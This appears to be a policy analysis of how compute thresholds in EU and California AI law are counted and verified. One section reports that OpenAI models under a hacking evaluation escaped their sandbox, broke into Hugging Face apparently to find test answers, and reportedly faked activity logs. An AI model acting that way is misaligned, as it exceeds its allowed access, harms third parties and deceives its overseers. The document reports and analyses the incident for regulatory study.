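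The EU requires an estimate of training compute before pre-training starts, when the company has already generated its synthetic text and knows how much compute that took. Adding the planned pre-training gives 1.02 × 10^25, so the company would have to notify the Commission before it had planned any reinforcement learning. Here the EU's broader rule makes the outcome easier to predict than the Forum's would. If the company later doubled its reinforcement learning, the Forum's total would be 9.6 × 10^24 without rollouts and 1.04 × 10^25 with them, and the brief doesn't settle whether rollouts count.

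Counting failed runs has the opposite effect. Suppose the company had used no synthetic data and planned a total of 9.7 × 10^24. If it abandoned one reinforcement learning run and restarted that stage, the first principle would raise its total to 1.04 × 10^25. No developer can know in advance that it will have to restart a run, so a regulator that counted failed runs would have to accept some late notifications.

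Frequent revisions would add to the uncertainty. Erben and colleagues say a typical large training run lasts two to four months, so rules revised every three months could change during a run. They warn that a developer might then have to reconsider its plans for releasing the model. Regulators could avoid this by applying the counting rules in force when pre-training began.

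## California's 10^26 line and the models that fell below it

California's counting rule is much shorter than the EU's. SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines the models it covers in two sentences, with no annex or worked examples. Two events in 2026 tested the definition. In July, models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that the law did not require a report. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which would put them below the law's threshold.

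### The definition, phrase by phrase

The California Department of Technology, which must review the definition of a frontier model every year, quotes it on its website. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total must include "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

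California's definition counts "integer or floating-point operations" at any precision, but it doesn't specify whether a combined multiply-and-add is one operation or two. Chip makers count it as two. A model trained with 1.6 × 10^26 operations by their convention would fall below the 10^26 threshold, at 8 × 10^25, if each multiply-and-add counted as one, and a developer could argue for either count. The definition also doesn't mention the operations used to recompute activations, which can add a third to the total.

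"The original training run" clearly covers pre-training, but it is less clear whether it covers generating synthetic data. The department's text refers to computing *for* the run, which could include preparing the data, and "shall include" suggests that the list is incomplete. Suppose a developer uses 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and another 1.2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic text. Its total is 1.09 × 10^26 if the synthetic text counts, which is above California's line, and 9.7 × 10^25 if it doesn't, which is below. The EU's recital names synthetic data generation, so the Commission had a basis for counting it. California has no such text, and a developer would presumably leave it out unless a court rejected that reading.

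The law's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes generating rollouts, because a model can't learn this way without them. This holds even though generating them doesn't change any parameters. It matters for reasoning models, whose rollouts can take more operations than the parameter updates. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers training a separate reward model.

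The definition doesn't mention distillation, so a teacher's training probably stays out of its student's total, as it does under New York's current law.

The definition also lacks the estimation method and margin of error that the EU's guidelines provide. A California developer whose best estimate is 9.5 × 10^25, give or take 20%, has no official guidance on whether to treat the model as covered.

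### Whose compute counts

SB 53 puts its duties on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of compute to train it. Because intention is enough, a developer that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP has duties from the first day of training.

The same wording could exempt a company that builds on someone else's model. In criticizing SB 1047, Pistillo and Villalobos gave the example of a company that trains Llama 3.1 405B with another 9 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.28 × 10^26. Under SB 53 the result is a frontier model, because the total includes both the original run and the later training. But the company used only 9 × 10^25, which is less than 10^26, so on a literal reading no frontier developer would be responsible for the model. The state could reply that the definition of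 a developer refers back to the "technical specifications" for a model, which include the original run, and both readings seem defensible.

The law places heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators first added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. According to the committee's later analysis, they then responded to opponents' concerns by raising the figure to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation, so changing the 10^26 figure now takes a new law.

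### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had confined the models to an environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it before OpenAI had connected it to its own testing.

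OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. No injuries were reported in the accounts of the attack.

### Why the law did not require a report

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute, California Legislature's *CA SB53*, lists four kinds of incident:

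- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

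The duty to report therefore applies only if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and the event is on the list. Public explanations differ on which condition the hack did not meet.

State officials have been vague about which threshold they mean. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He could have meant the compute threshold or the seriousness of the incident. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law was never meant to cover all cyberattacks connected with AI companies, which suggests he meant the kind of incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.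 Her remark could also refer to either compute or the incident itself.

KQED attributes the gap to the law's list of incidents, which it says covers only events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's. KQED's account omits the item on deception, which requires no injury and which the hack may have come close to meeting. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The exclusion for evaluations is also narrower than KQED suggests. It covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The state would still have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a demanding condition.

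OpenAI's proposals also suggest that the problem was the incident rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposals Constantin describes don't include a lower compute threshold. If every model in the attack had been below 10^26, these amendments would not have covered the incident, because they would still apply only to frontier models. So OpenAI either believes that at least one of the models was above the threshold or overlooked the question.

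The state's November report supports much the same conclusion. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announces the report, lists recommendations that include expanding incident reporting and requiring independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The announcement does not give the compute threshold as a reason that the hack fell outside the law.

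The main source for the compute explanation is Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He said in December that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. But he also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures, so his statement is weak evidence about OpenAI's models.

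The law's list of reportable incidents probably excluded the hack, at least on the state's reading. OpenAI has not published the compute totals needed to tell whether the 10^26 threshold would have excluded it too. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack, although it used the same threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made the hack reportable unless legislators also widened the list, and widening the list alone would have been enough only if one of the models was above 10^26.

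Outsiders can't easily check how developers apply these tests, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

### Anthropic's disclosure

McCandlish's statement of 4 December was mainly about Anthropic's own models. IT之家 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some took considerably less. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the models' training compute, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

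The statement would mean little if it covered only pre-training, because reinforcement learning could have taken the models past the threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Neither account explains how the figure was calculated or gives a total for any particular model, so it is unclear whether Anthropic counted synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned runs.

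A reply to the post by Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of unreleased and undisclosed models, shows how far an outsider's figure can move. He had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens for each. After the disclosure he lowered this to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. The short formula gives:

- Old guess: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
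- New guess: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Under the new guess, the model could use another 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP after pre-training, or 37% of the pre-training compute, before reaching 10^26. If Anthropic had used as large a share of its compute after pre-training as Cursor did for Composer 2, the total would be about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The guess fits the disclosure only if Anthropic used a much smaller share.

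Nesov also speculates that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5, a larger Anthropic model. The missing method matters here because Anthropic may have left out the compute used to train the teacher model, as SB 53 seems to allow. A model counted that way could fall well below 10^26 even if much of its ability came from a training run above it.

Nesov expects the larger Mythos and Fable models to be exceptions. A single model above 10^26 is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But the law requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for a Claude model below the threshold, though it could do so voluntarily.

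GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a reprint of a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. If some of the most capable models are outside the law's definition, the state depends on their developers to volunteer that evidence.

The disclosure also served Anthropic's interests, since it presented the company as more efficient than its rivals less than a month after it went public. But McCandlish also conceded that a threshold Anthropic had supported misses most of the company's own models.

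### The proposal for 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes its training is more efficient and so more of its models fall between the two thresholds.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, objects that the lower threshold would cover start-ups. The estimated cost of training partly supports his objection, because a well-funded start-up can afford the roughly $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

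The burden on start-ups would depend on how legislators made the change. If they changed only the number in the definition of a frontier model, a start-up that trained a model above 10^25 operations would become a frontier developer. It would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the heavier duties would still apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If legislators limited the new threshold to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, start-ups below that revenue would gain no new duties, and Sacks's objection would be much weaker.

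The models discussed so far show who is in between.

| Model | Training compute, in FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 models | 7.3 × 10^25 (Nesov's new guess, pre-training only) | Yes | No |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25, if it saw 30 trillion tokens | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Composer 2 | 1.2 to 2.4 × 10^25 (estimate) | Yes | No |
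| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

Composer 2 is the best example for Sacks, because Cursor is a young software company that started from another developer's open model. It also shows that a lower threshold would still leave it unclear whose compute counts. Cursor's own share was about three-quarters of the total, or between 9 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25. If only that share counts, Cursor could be above or below a 10^25 threshold.

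The same duties might be harder for small companies to meet than for large ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a similar worry from one expert, who thinks OpenAI's proposed amendments could protect the company's lead by hindering its competitors. OpenAI has said its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

### How many models each threshold would catch

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives wide 90% ranges for its 2028 projections: 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a central figure of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a central figure of 81. On the central figures, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would catch only about twice as many models, because training runs are projected to keep growing and many of the models above 10^25 would also be above 10^26.

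Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on that expectation. If leading developers can improve their models without much larger runs, fewer models will pass 10^26 than the forecast projects, and more of the important ones will fall between the two thresholds. Lowering the threshold would then make a bigger difference than the forecast implies.

Counting models also overstates the state's workload, because one company can release many of them and, under SB 53, cover them all with a single safety framework.

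A lower threshold would need revising too. Nesov estimates that new training methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. If developers found a similar improvement every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, which would shorten that period.

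The forecast also includes a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. The number of new models covered each year would be steadier, at 14 to 16. But a developer would need to know the size of the largest run, and developers usually keep such figures secret.

### The yearly review

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The stated aim is for the frontier model definition to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". McCandlish's statement that models which pushed the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP is directly relevant to that aim.

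The department has to take five things into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes.
2. The views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies.
3. Whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them.
4. How simple it is to determine whether the law covers a developer or model.
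5. Whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

A threshold of 10^25 would match the EU's, which helps on the first point. There is no comprehensive federal AI law to follow yet, but *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress announced two bills in November, one of which would set a federal minimum for AI legislation.

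The other points concern how the state counts compute more than the threshold it picks. At either threshold, a developer that doesn't know whether generating synthetic data counts may be unable to tell in advance whether the law applies. The review could therefore help as much by recommending a counting method as by recommending a new threshold.

The department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face hack and six months before Anthropic's disclosure. It can still consider both, since the law requires it to assess recent evidence, but the public could not comment on them through that process.

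The department can only recommend changes, but according to KPMG (2026), New York's law makes an office in the state's financial regulator responsible for updating definitions as technology and standards develop.

### Covering companies by revenue or research spending

A law could avoid most disputes about counting by selecting companies by size instead of models by compute. It would then cover every model those companies make, including unreleased models and models distilled from a larger one. SB 53 already does part of this with its revenue test, but a company has to pass the compute threshold first.

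The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists training a system with over 10^26 operations as one of several measures of size. The others include more than $500 million a year in spending on AI research and development, more than $500 million in revenue from AI products, and more than 500 employees working on AI.

Measured against the criteria for California's review, the options compare roughly as follows.

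| Criterion | Training compute | Revenue | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training? | Mostly, but later training can add to it | Yes, from the previous year | Yes, if the law uses the previous year |
| Simple to determine? | Only with clear counting rules | Yes | Only with a definition of AI research |
| Can outsiders verify it? | With difficulty | Easily for listed companies | Partly, from company accounts |
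| Matches other laws? | 10^25 in the EU, 10^26 in New York and Illinois | $500 million in New York | No close match among the laws compared here |

Revenue is the easiest test to apply, but it is a poor guide to what a company is training. A large retailer that fine-tunes small models could exceed a general revenue threshold, while a company that has raised billions but sold nothing would fall below it. A test based on research spending would cover the second company, but it would need its own accounting rules, for example on whether to count a chip that serves customers by day and trains models by night.

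A spending test of $500 million would also exempt far more companies than a compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $500 million would pay for seven runs of 10^26 FLOP, or about 70 of 10^25. A developer could therefore train a very large model and stay below the spending limit, especially if its methods were as efficient as Anthropic describes. Covering developers that meet either test would close that gap, but the disputes about how to count compute would remain.

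A law that covered companies based on their size would still have to specify which of their models need a report. Otherwise, a large developer would have to assess every small experimental model it trained. Compute could be used to set the limit, and a mistake in the count would then matter less because the company's general duties would apply regardless of the count.

California may act before the yearly review. The November report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, and Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January. Governor Newsom is preparing an order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). A new bill, the Assure Act, would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development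 of models, and would require outside auditors (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

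## Checking a declared total from outside

One criterion in California's yearly review is whether someone other than the developer can verify that the law covers a model. For now, regulators mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes SB 53 as a law under which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies can check it. It argues that California still needs to strengthen the institutions that would check this evidence.

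A regulator can't check a declared total, such as 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, without the numbers behind it and evidence from a source other than the developer for at least some of those numbers.

### What a useful report would contain

| Input | What a regulator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Active parameters, and tokens for each training stage | Count the operations from the model's design |
| Chip type, and chip-hours for each stage | Count them again from the hardware |
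| Number formats | Choose the right peak rating |
| Utilization, and how the developer calculated it | Find recomputed activations and idle time |
| Tokens generated, including discarded ones, and the generator's size | Add rollouts and synthetic data |
| Starting models, merged models and teachers | Trace compute from earlier projects |
| Abandoned runs | Account for leftover chip-hours |

With the total, the chip-hours and the number format, a regulator can already run a simple test:

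**implied utilization = declared total ÷ (chips × seconds × peak rating)**

A result above 100% is impossible, and one far outside Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50% needs an explanation. Four totals from earlier sections show what the test can and can't detect.

| Total, in FLOP | Most the chips could do | Implied utilization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 (16-bit) | 35% | Plausible |
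| DeepSeek-V3, all parameters: 6.0 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 (8-bit) | Over 300% | Impossible |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters: 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 (8-bit) | 17% | Low, so worth a question |
| Llama 4 Maverick: 2.2 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 (16-bit) | 26% | Plausible, but without the teacher |

The test immediately reveals the mistake of counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters. But it can only reveal an omission that affects just one of the two estimates, so it doesn't show that Maverick's total leaves out the teacher model's compute. Meta's reported chip-hours leave out most or all of that compute too.

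Low implied utilization can be a sign that the declared total is too low. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP and reports 9.5 million H100-hours of 16-bit training. The implied utilization is 27%, which a slow network could explain. But at 40% utilization, the same hours would give 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, so the regulator should ask how the chips were used.

A hardware-based count can check a design-based count only if their inputs come from separate records. A hardware-based count that uses model FLOP utilization, which is itself calculated from the model's design, partly repeats the design-based count. A cloud company's invoice is better evidence than the developer's own records because the developer didn't write it.

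### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The United States came close to requiring regular compute reports. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, which the Federal Register (2024) printed in full, to carry out the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110. It had already sent a mandatory survey to companies in January. Under the proposal, companies would have emailed the Bureau every quarter if they were doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

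- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with networking above 300 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity"

The Bureau would then have sent questions, with 30 days to answer and seven more for any clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row.

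The proposal settled two counting questions that the executive order had left open. It would have counted a multiply-and-add as two operations, and its phrase "without sparsity" excluded the sparse chip ratings. But it didn't name a number format, so the number of H100s needed to reach the cluster threshold could still have varied twofold depending on the reading, compared with fourfold under the order.

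The rule for models was less clear. The Bureau defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning, but its threshold applied to a "training run", and it did not explain in the proposal whether developers should add separate runs together. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold, but neither run would exceed it on its own.

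The reports also might not have allowed anyone to check the count. The Bureau's questions had to cover training activities and their security, ownership of the model's parameters, safety test results, and other information about safety or national security. This list did not include tokens, parameter counts or chip-hours, but it was only a minimum, so the Bureau could have asked for them.

The burden would have been small. The Bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the new respondents together would need 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each.

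The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on two months later, so the quarterly reports never began.

### Estimating without the developer's help

When a developer doesn't publish the inputs, outsiders have to infer them. Epoch AI bases its estimates on public statements about cost or cluster size, the speed and price of the online service, and test scores. A fast service suggests a small model because a chip has to load the model's active parameters from memory to write each token. Epoch AI used speed and price to estimate that GPT-4o has roughly 200 billion parameters. The number of training tokens is harder to infer. If an outsider's estimate could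 be off by a factor of two for the parameters and three for the tokens, the compute total could be off by a factor of six.

An outsider can make a rougher estimate from test scores, by finding models with similar scores and known compute and assuming that the model in question took about as much. This method overestimates compute when the developer is efficient, which Anthropic says happened with its Claude models. It is also circular for a regulator, because the law uses compute to predict capability in the first place.

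Besides the "confident" and "likely" labels, which stand for factors of three and ten, Epoch AI has a "speculative" one for a factor of about 30. An estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore mean:

- confident: 1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25
- likely: 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26
- speculative: 1 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^26

Even a confident outside estimate shows which side of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold a model is on only if the estimate is below about 3.3 × 10^24 or above 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU allows providers a 30% error in their own estimates. Regulators can use outside estimates to decide which providers to question, but the estimates are a poor basis for a fine.

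### Cloud billing and usage records

A cloud company's bills put a ceiling on a run's compute, as the chip-hours did for Llama 3.1 405B. The same calculation in reverse gives the fewest hours a run needs to reach a threshold:

| Threshold | H100-hours at 16 bits | H100-hours at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 28 million | 14 million |

A customer below the 8-bit figure can't have crossed the threshold on those chips with 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. If a customer is above that figure, the regulator needs more information.

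The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The cloud company would check for that notification before giving the developer access to the chips. Politics aside, the board considers the system technically feasible.

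Unlike bills, usage records give some indication of what the chips did, such as how many worked on one job and how much data they exchanged. Pre-training occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips have to combine their updates to the model at every step. Serving customers involves many small groups of chips that exchange little data with each other, and the load varies with the time of day. But reinforcement learning rollouts can look much like customer traffic, because they are also generated text.

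A developer can also split its computing between cloud companies. If two companies each supplied 15 million H100-hours, both would conclude that a 16-bit run couldn't have reached 10^26, although the combined 30 million hours allow up to 1.07 × 10^26. Only a regulator that added up both companies' records would notice. The board warns that developers could rent chips in another country. A company that trains a model in its own cluster, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, has no cloud bill.

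### Energy use and chip inventories

For companies with their own data centers, a regulator could use the number of chips they own to set an upper limit on their training compute. About 320 H100s running at full 16-bit speed for a year can't quite do 10^25 operations, and a company with 150 of them couldn't reach that threshold in a year even at 8 bits. For large developers, the upper limit is too high to be useful. Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s could do 7.7 × 10^26 operations in a year at full speed, or 3.1 × 10^26 at 40% utilization, enough to train eight models like Llama 3.1 405B.

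An inventory depends on knowing where the chips are. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, so a regulator could count them near the source. After that, smuggling and resale make the count less reliable.

Power meters show whether the chips were running. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so the 30.84 million hours for Llama 3.1 405B come to at most 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. If a developer declared half those hours and the meter showed 20 gigawatt-hours, the declaration would be wrong. Meta's experience suggests that the timing of power use can also help distinguish training from answering customers' requests, which don't arrive in step. In a large training run, all the chips pause or resume together, and Meta reported that this could swing its data center's demand by tens of megawatts.

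Energy is a poor measure of arithmetic. A chip that is writing text spends much of its time waiting for memory but still draws considerable power. A meter also can't distinguish 16-bit training from 8-bit training, which doubles the ceiling on arithmetic. The board suggests fitting data centers with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors for the traffic between chips. These devices could show that their readings were authentic, but not what the chips were calculating.

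### Training records that an auditor can partly rerun

A training run leaves records: the code, the data in order, and copies of the model saved along the way. An auditor can take one saved copy, train it on the data that the developer lists for the next stretch, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the developer used twice as many tokens as it declared, the two won't match.

Rerunning all of the training would cost as much as the original run, so the auditor reruns a random sample of the stretches between saved copies of the model. Suppose a developer saved 1,000 copies during a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Rerunning 30 stretches takes 3% of the compute, or about $800,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. If the records are false for 10% of the stretches, the auditor has a 96% chance of picking at least one of those. If they are false for only 1%, the chance is 26%. A developer that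 hid a training stage between two saved copies would therefore probably escape a random check, so the auditor should also rerun the stretches in which the parameters changed most.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested this kind of checking on small language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They added a test that takes less compute and relies on memorization. A model predicts text slightly better soon after training on it, so an auditor can check whether a saved copy of the model does unusually well on the data declared for the stretch of training just before it was saved. Their methods caught all the forgeries known from earlier research.

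One obstacle is that an honest rerun may not match the original exactly, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order and the rounding differences grow as training continues. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got exact matches across different types of Nvidia chip by calculating at higher precision and recording how the numbers were rounded. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has about 3,500 times as many. Storage is another obstacle. If each saved copy takes 12 bytes per parameter, including the running averages that training needs, 1,000 copies of a 405-billion-parameter model fill almost 5 petabytes.

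The most relevant prototype for checking rollouts comes from the company Prime Intellect. In 2025 it trained INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on rollouts that volunteers around the world generated on their own machines. Prime Intellect couldn't trust the volunteers to run the right model, so each one sent a short fingerprint of the model's internal values along with the text. The method, called TOPLOC, uses 258 bytes of fingerprint data for every 32 tokens. The checker processes the finished text in one pass, which is much faster than generating it again, and compares the fingerprints. In Prime Intellect's tests, the method always detected a changed model, prompt or number format.

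However, Prime Intellect was guarding against people who claimed work they hadn't done, while a regulator has to worry about developers leaving out work they did. A developer could submit perfect fingerprints for the rollouts it used and omit the three-quarters it threw away. Rerunning the records can confirm the declared work, but a regulator would need a full account of the chips' time to rule out undeclared work.

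### Signals and logs from the chips

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check a developer's account of its training. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. Inspectors would read the logs from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to use its training records to explain every fingerprint. The plan also required a register of who owned which chips.

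The scheme is efficient because only a sample of chips needs to be checked. If a company owned 500,000 chips and used 16,384 of them for a hidden run, the same number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a random sample of 100 would include at least one chip from that run about 96% of the time. A single unexplained fingerprint is enough to start an investigation.

Today's chips report less than that, but some of what they report is useful. Nvidia's monitoring software can record how much of the time a chip's matrix-multiplying circuits are busy, a direct measure of utilization. This measure includes the work of recomputing activations, so a regulator that excludes that work from its count would have to subtract it. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-center owners track power use, utilization and network links across all their chips. Owners run this software for their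 own benefit, and a regulator that relied on it would need some protection against altered readings.

Recent chips also offer confidential computing, which seals off data while the chip processes it. A developer and a regulator could agree on a program that reads the training logs and outputs only the total, or only whether it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The board doubts that confidential computing would withstand every attack by a government, and the program can't correct false logs.

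Building checks into the chips would take a few years, according to the board, and experts disagree about whether this would work between rival states. Optimists expect production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. National regulators have an easier task because they can send inspectors and punish false statements.

### What the evidence can settle

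| Disputed item | Best evidence | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Invoices, inventories, power meters | Chips the regulator doesn't know about |
| Number format | Training code and a partial rerun | Little |
| Recomputed activations | Chip utilization compared with the design-based count | Little |
| Rollouts | Generation logs and fingerprints | Discarded attempts |
| Private synthetic data | The generator's logs | Whether the developer declared all of it |
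| Abandoned runs | Chip-hours that no declared run explains | Whether any of the work carried over |
| The developer's own teacher | The teacher's training records | Whether the developer disclosed the teacher |
| Another company's teacher | Invoices for its answers | Its size and training compute |

Telling rollouts from customer traffic is probably the hardest of these problems inside a single company. Suppose a developer attributes 4 million H100-hours to serving a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 10% utilization, those chips would generate about 7 trillion tokens. If customers paid for only 5 trillion, the other 2 trillion might be rollouts, which would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. But at 7% utilization, the chips would generate only the 5 trillion tokens that customers paid for. Utilization varies so much in serving that an auditor could hardly rule out either explanation without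 the logs of individual jobs.

If a developer trains its model on outputs bought from another company's model (the teacher), inspecting the developer can't establish how much compute went into the teacher, because only the seller knows the teacher's size and training history. A regulator with authority over both companies could ask the seller directly and keep the answer from the buyer. If the seller is in another country, the regulator may have to rely on an estimate like Epoch AI's. Rules that don't count the teacher's training, like the EU's, mostly avoid this problem.

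### Secrecy, cost and training at several sites

Parameter and token counts are commercial secrets, and the number and location of chips can reveal a country's strategic position. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. Regulators can reduce it in ordinary ways. The Commerce proposal would have protected companies' answers under the confidentiality provisions of the Defense Production Act. An auditor could also inspect the full records at the company's offices and report only the total.

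The cost of checking a declared total depends mainly on how close the model is to a threshold. Comparing an invoice with a token count takes little work and would be enough for a model at a tenth of the threshold. A partial rerun makes sense only when it is unclear whether the model crosses the threshold, and its $800,000 cost is small compared with the roughly $27 million that training Llama 3.1 405B would cost at the same prices.

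When a model is trained at several sites, each site's records cover only part of the run. The Commerce proposal defined a cluster by its fast internal network, so two halves joined by a slower link could each have fallen below the cluster threshold, though a training run above 10^26 operations would still have been reportable. INTELLECT-2 was spread much more widely. The machines that generated its rollouts belonged to many different people, and no single power meter or invoice covered them. When a threshold applies to models, the developer has to keep one record of the whole run that lists each site's chip-hours, and the regulator can then compare each entry with that site's own records.

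### What outside auditors have to check

The White House accord of September 2026 commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of the four layers in Mascellino's account involves a compute total. External auditors will soon assess whether each company's internal controls work, but those controls concern a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems.

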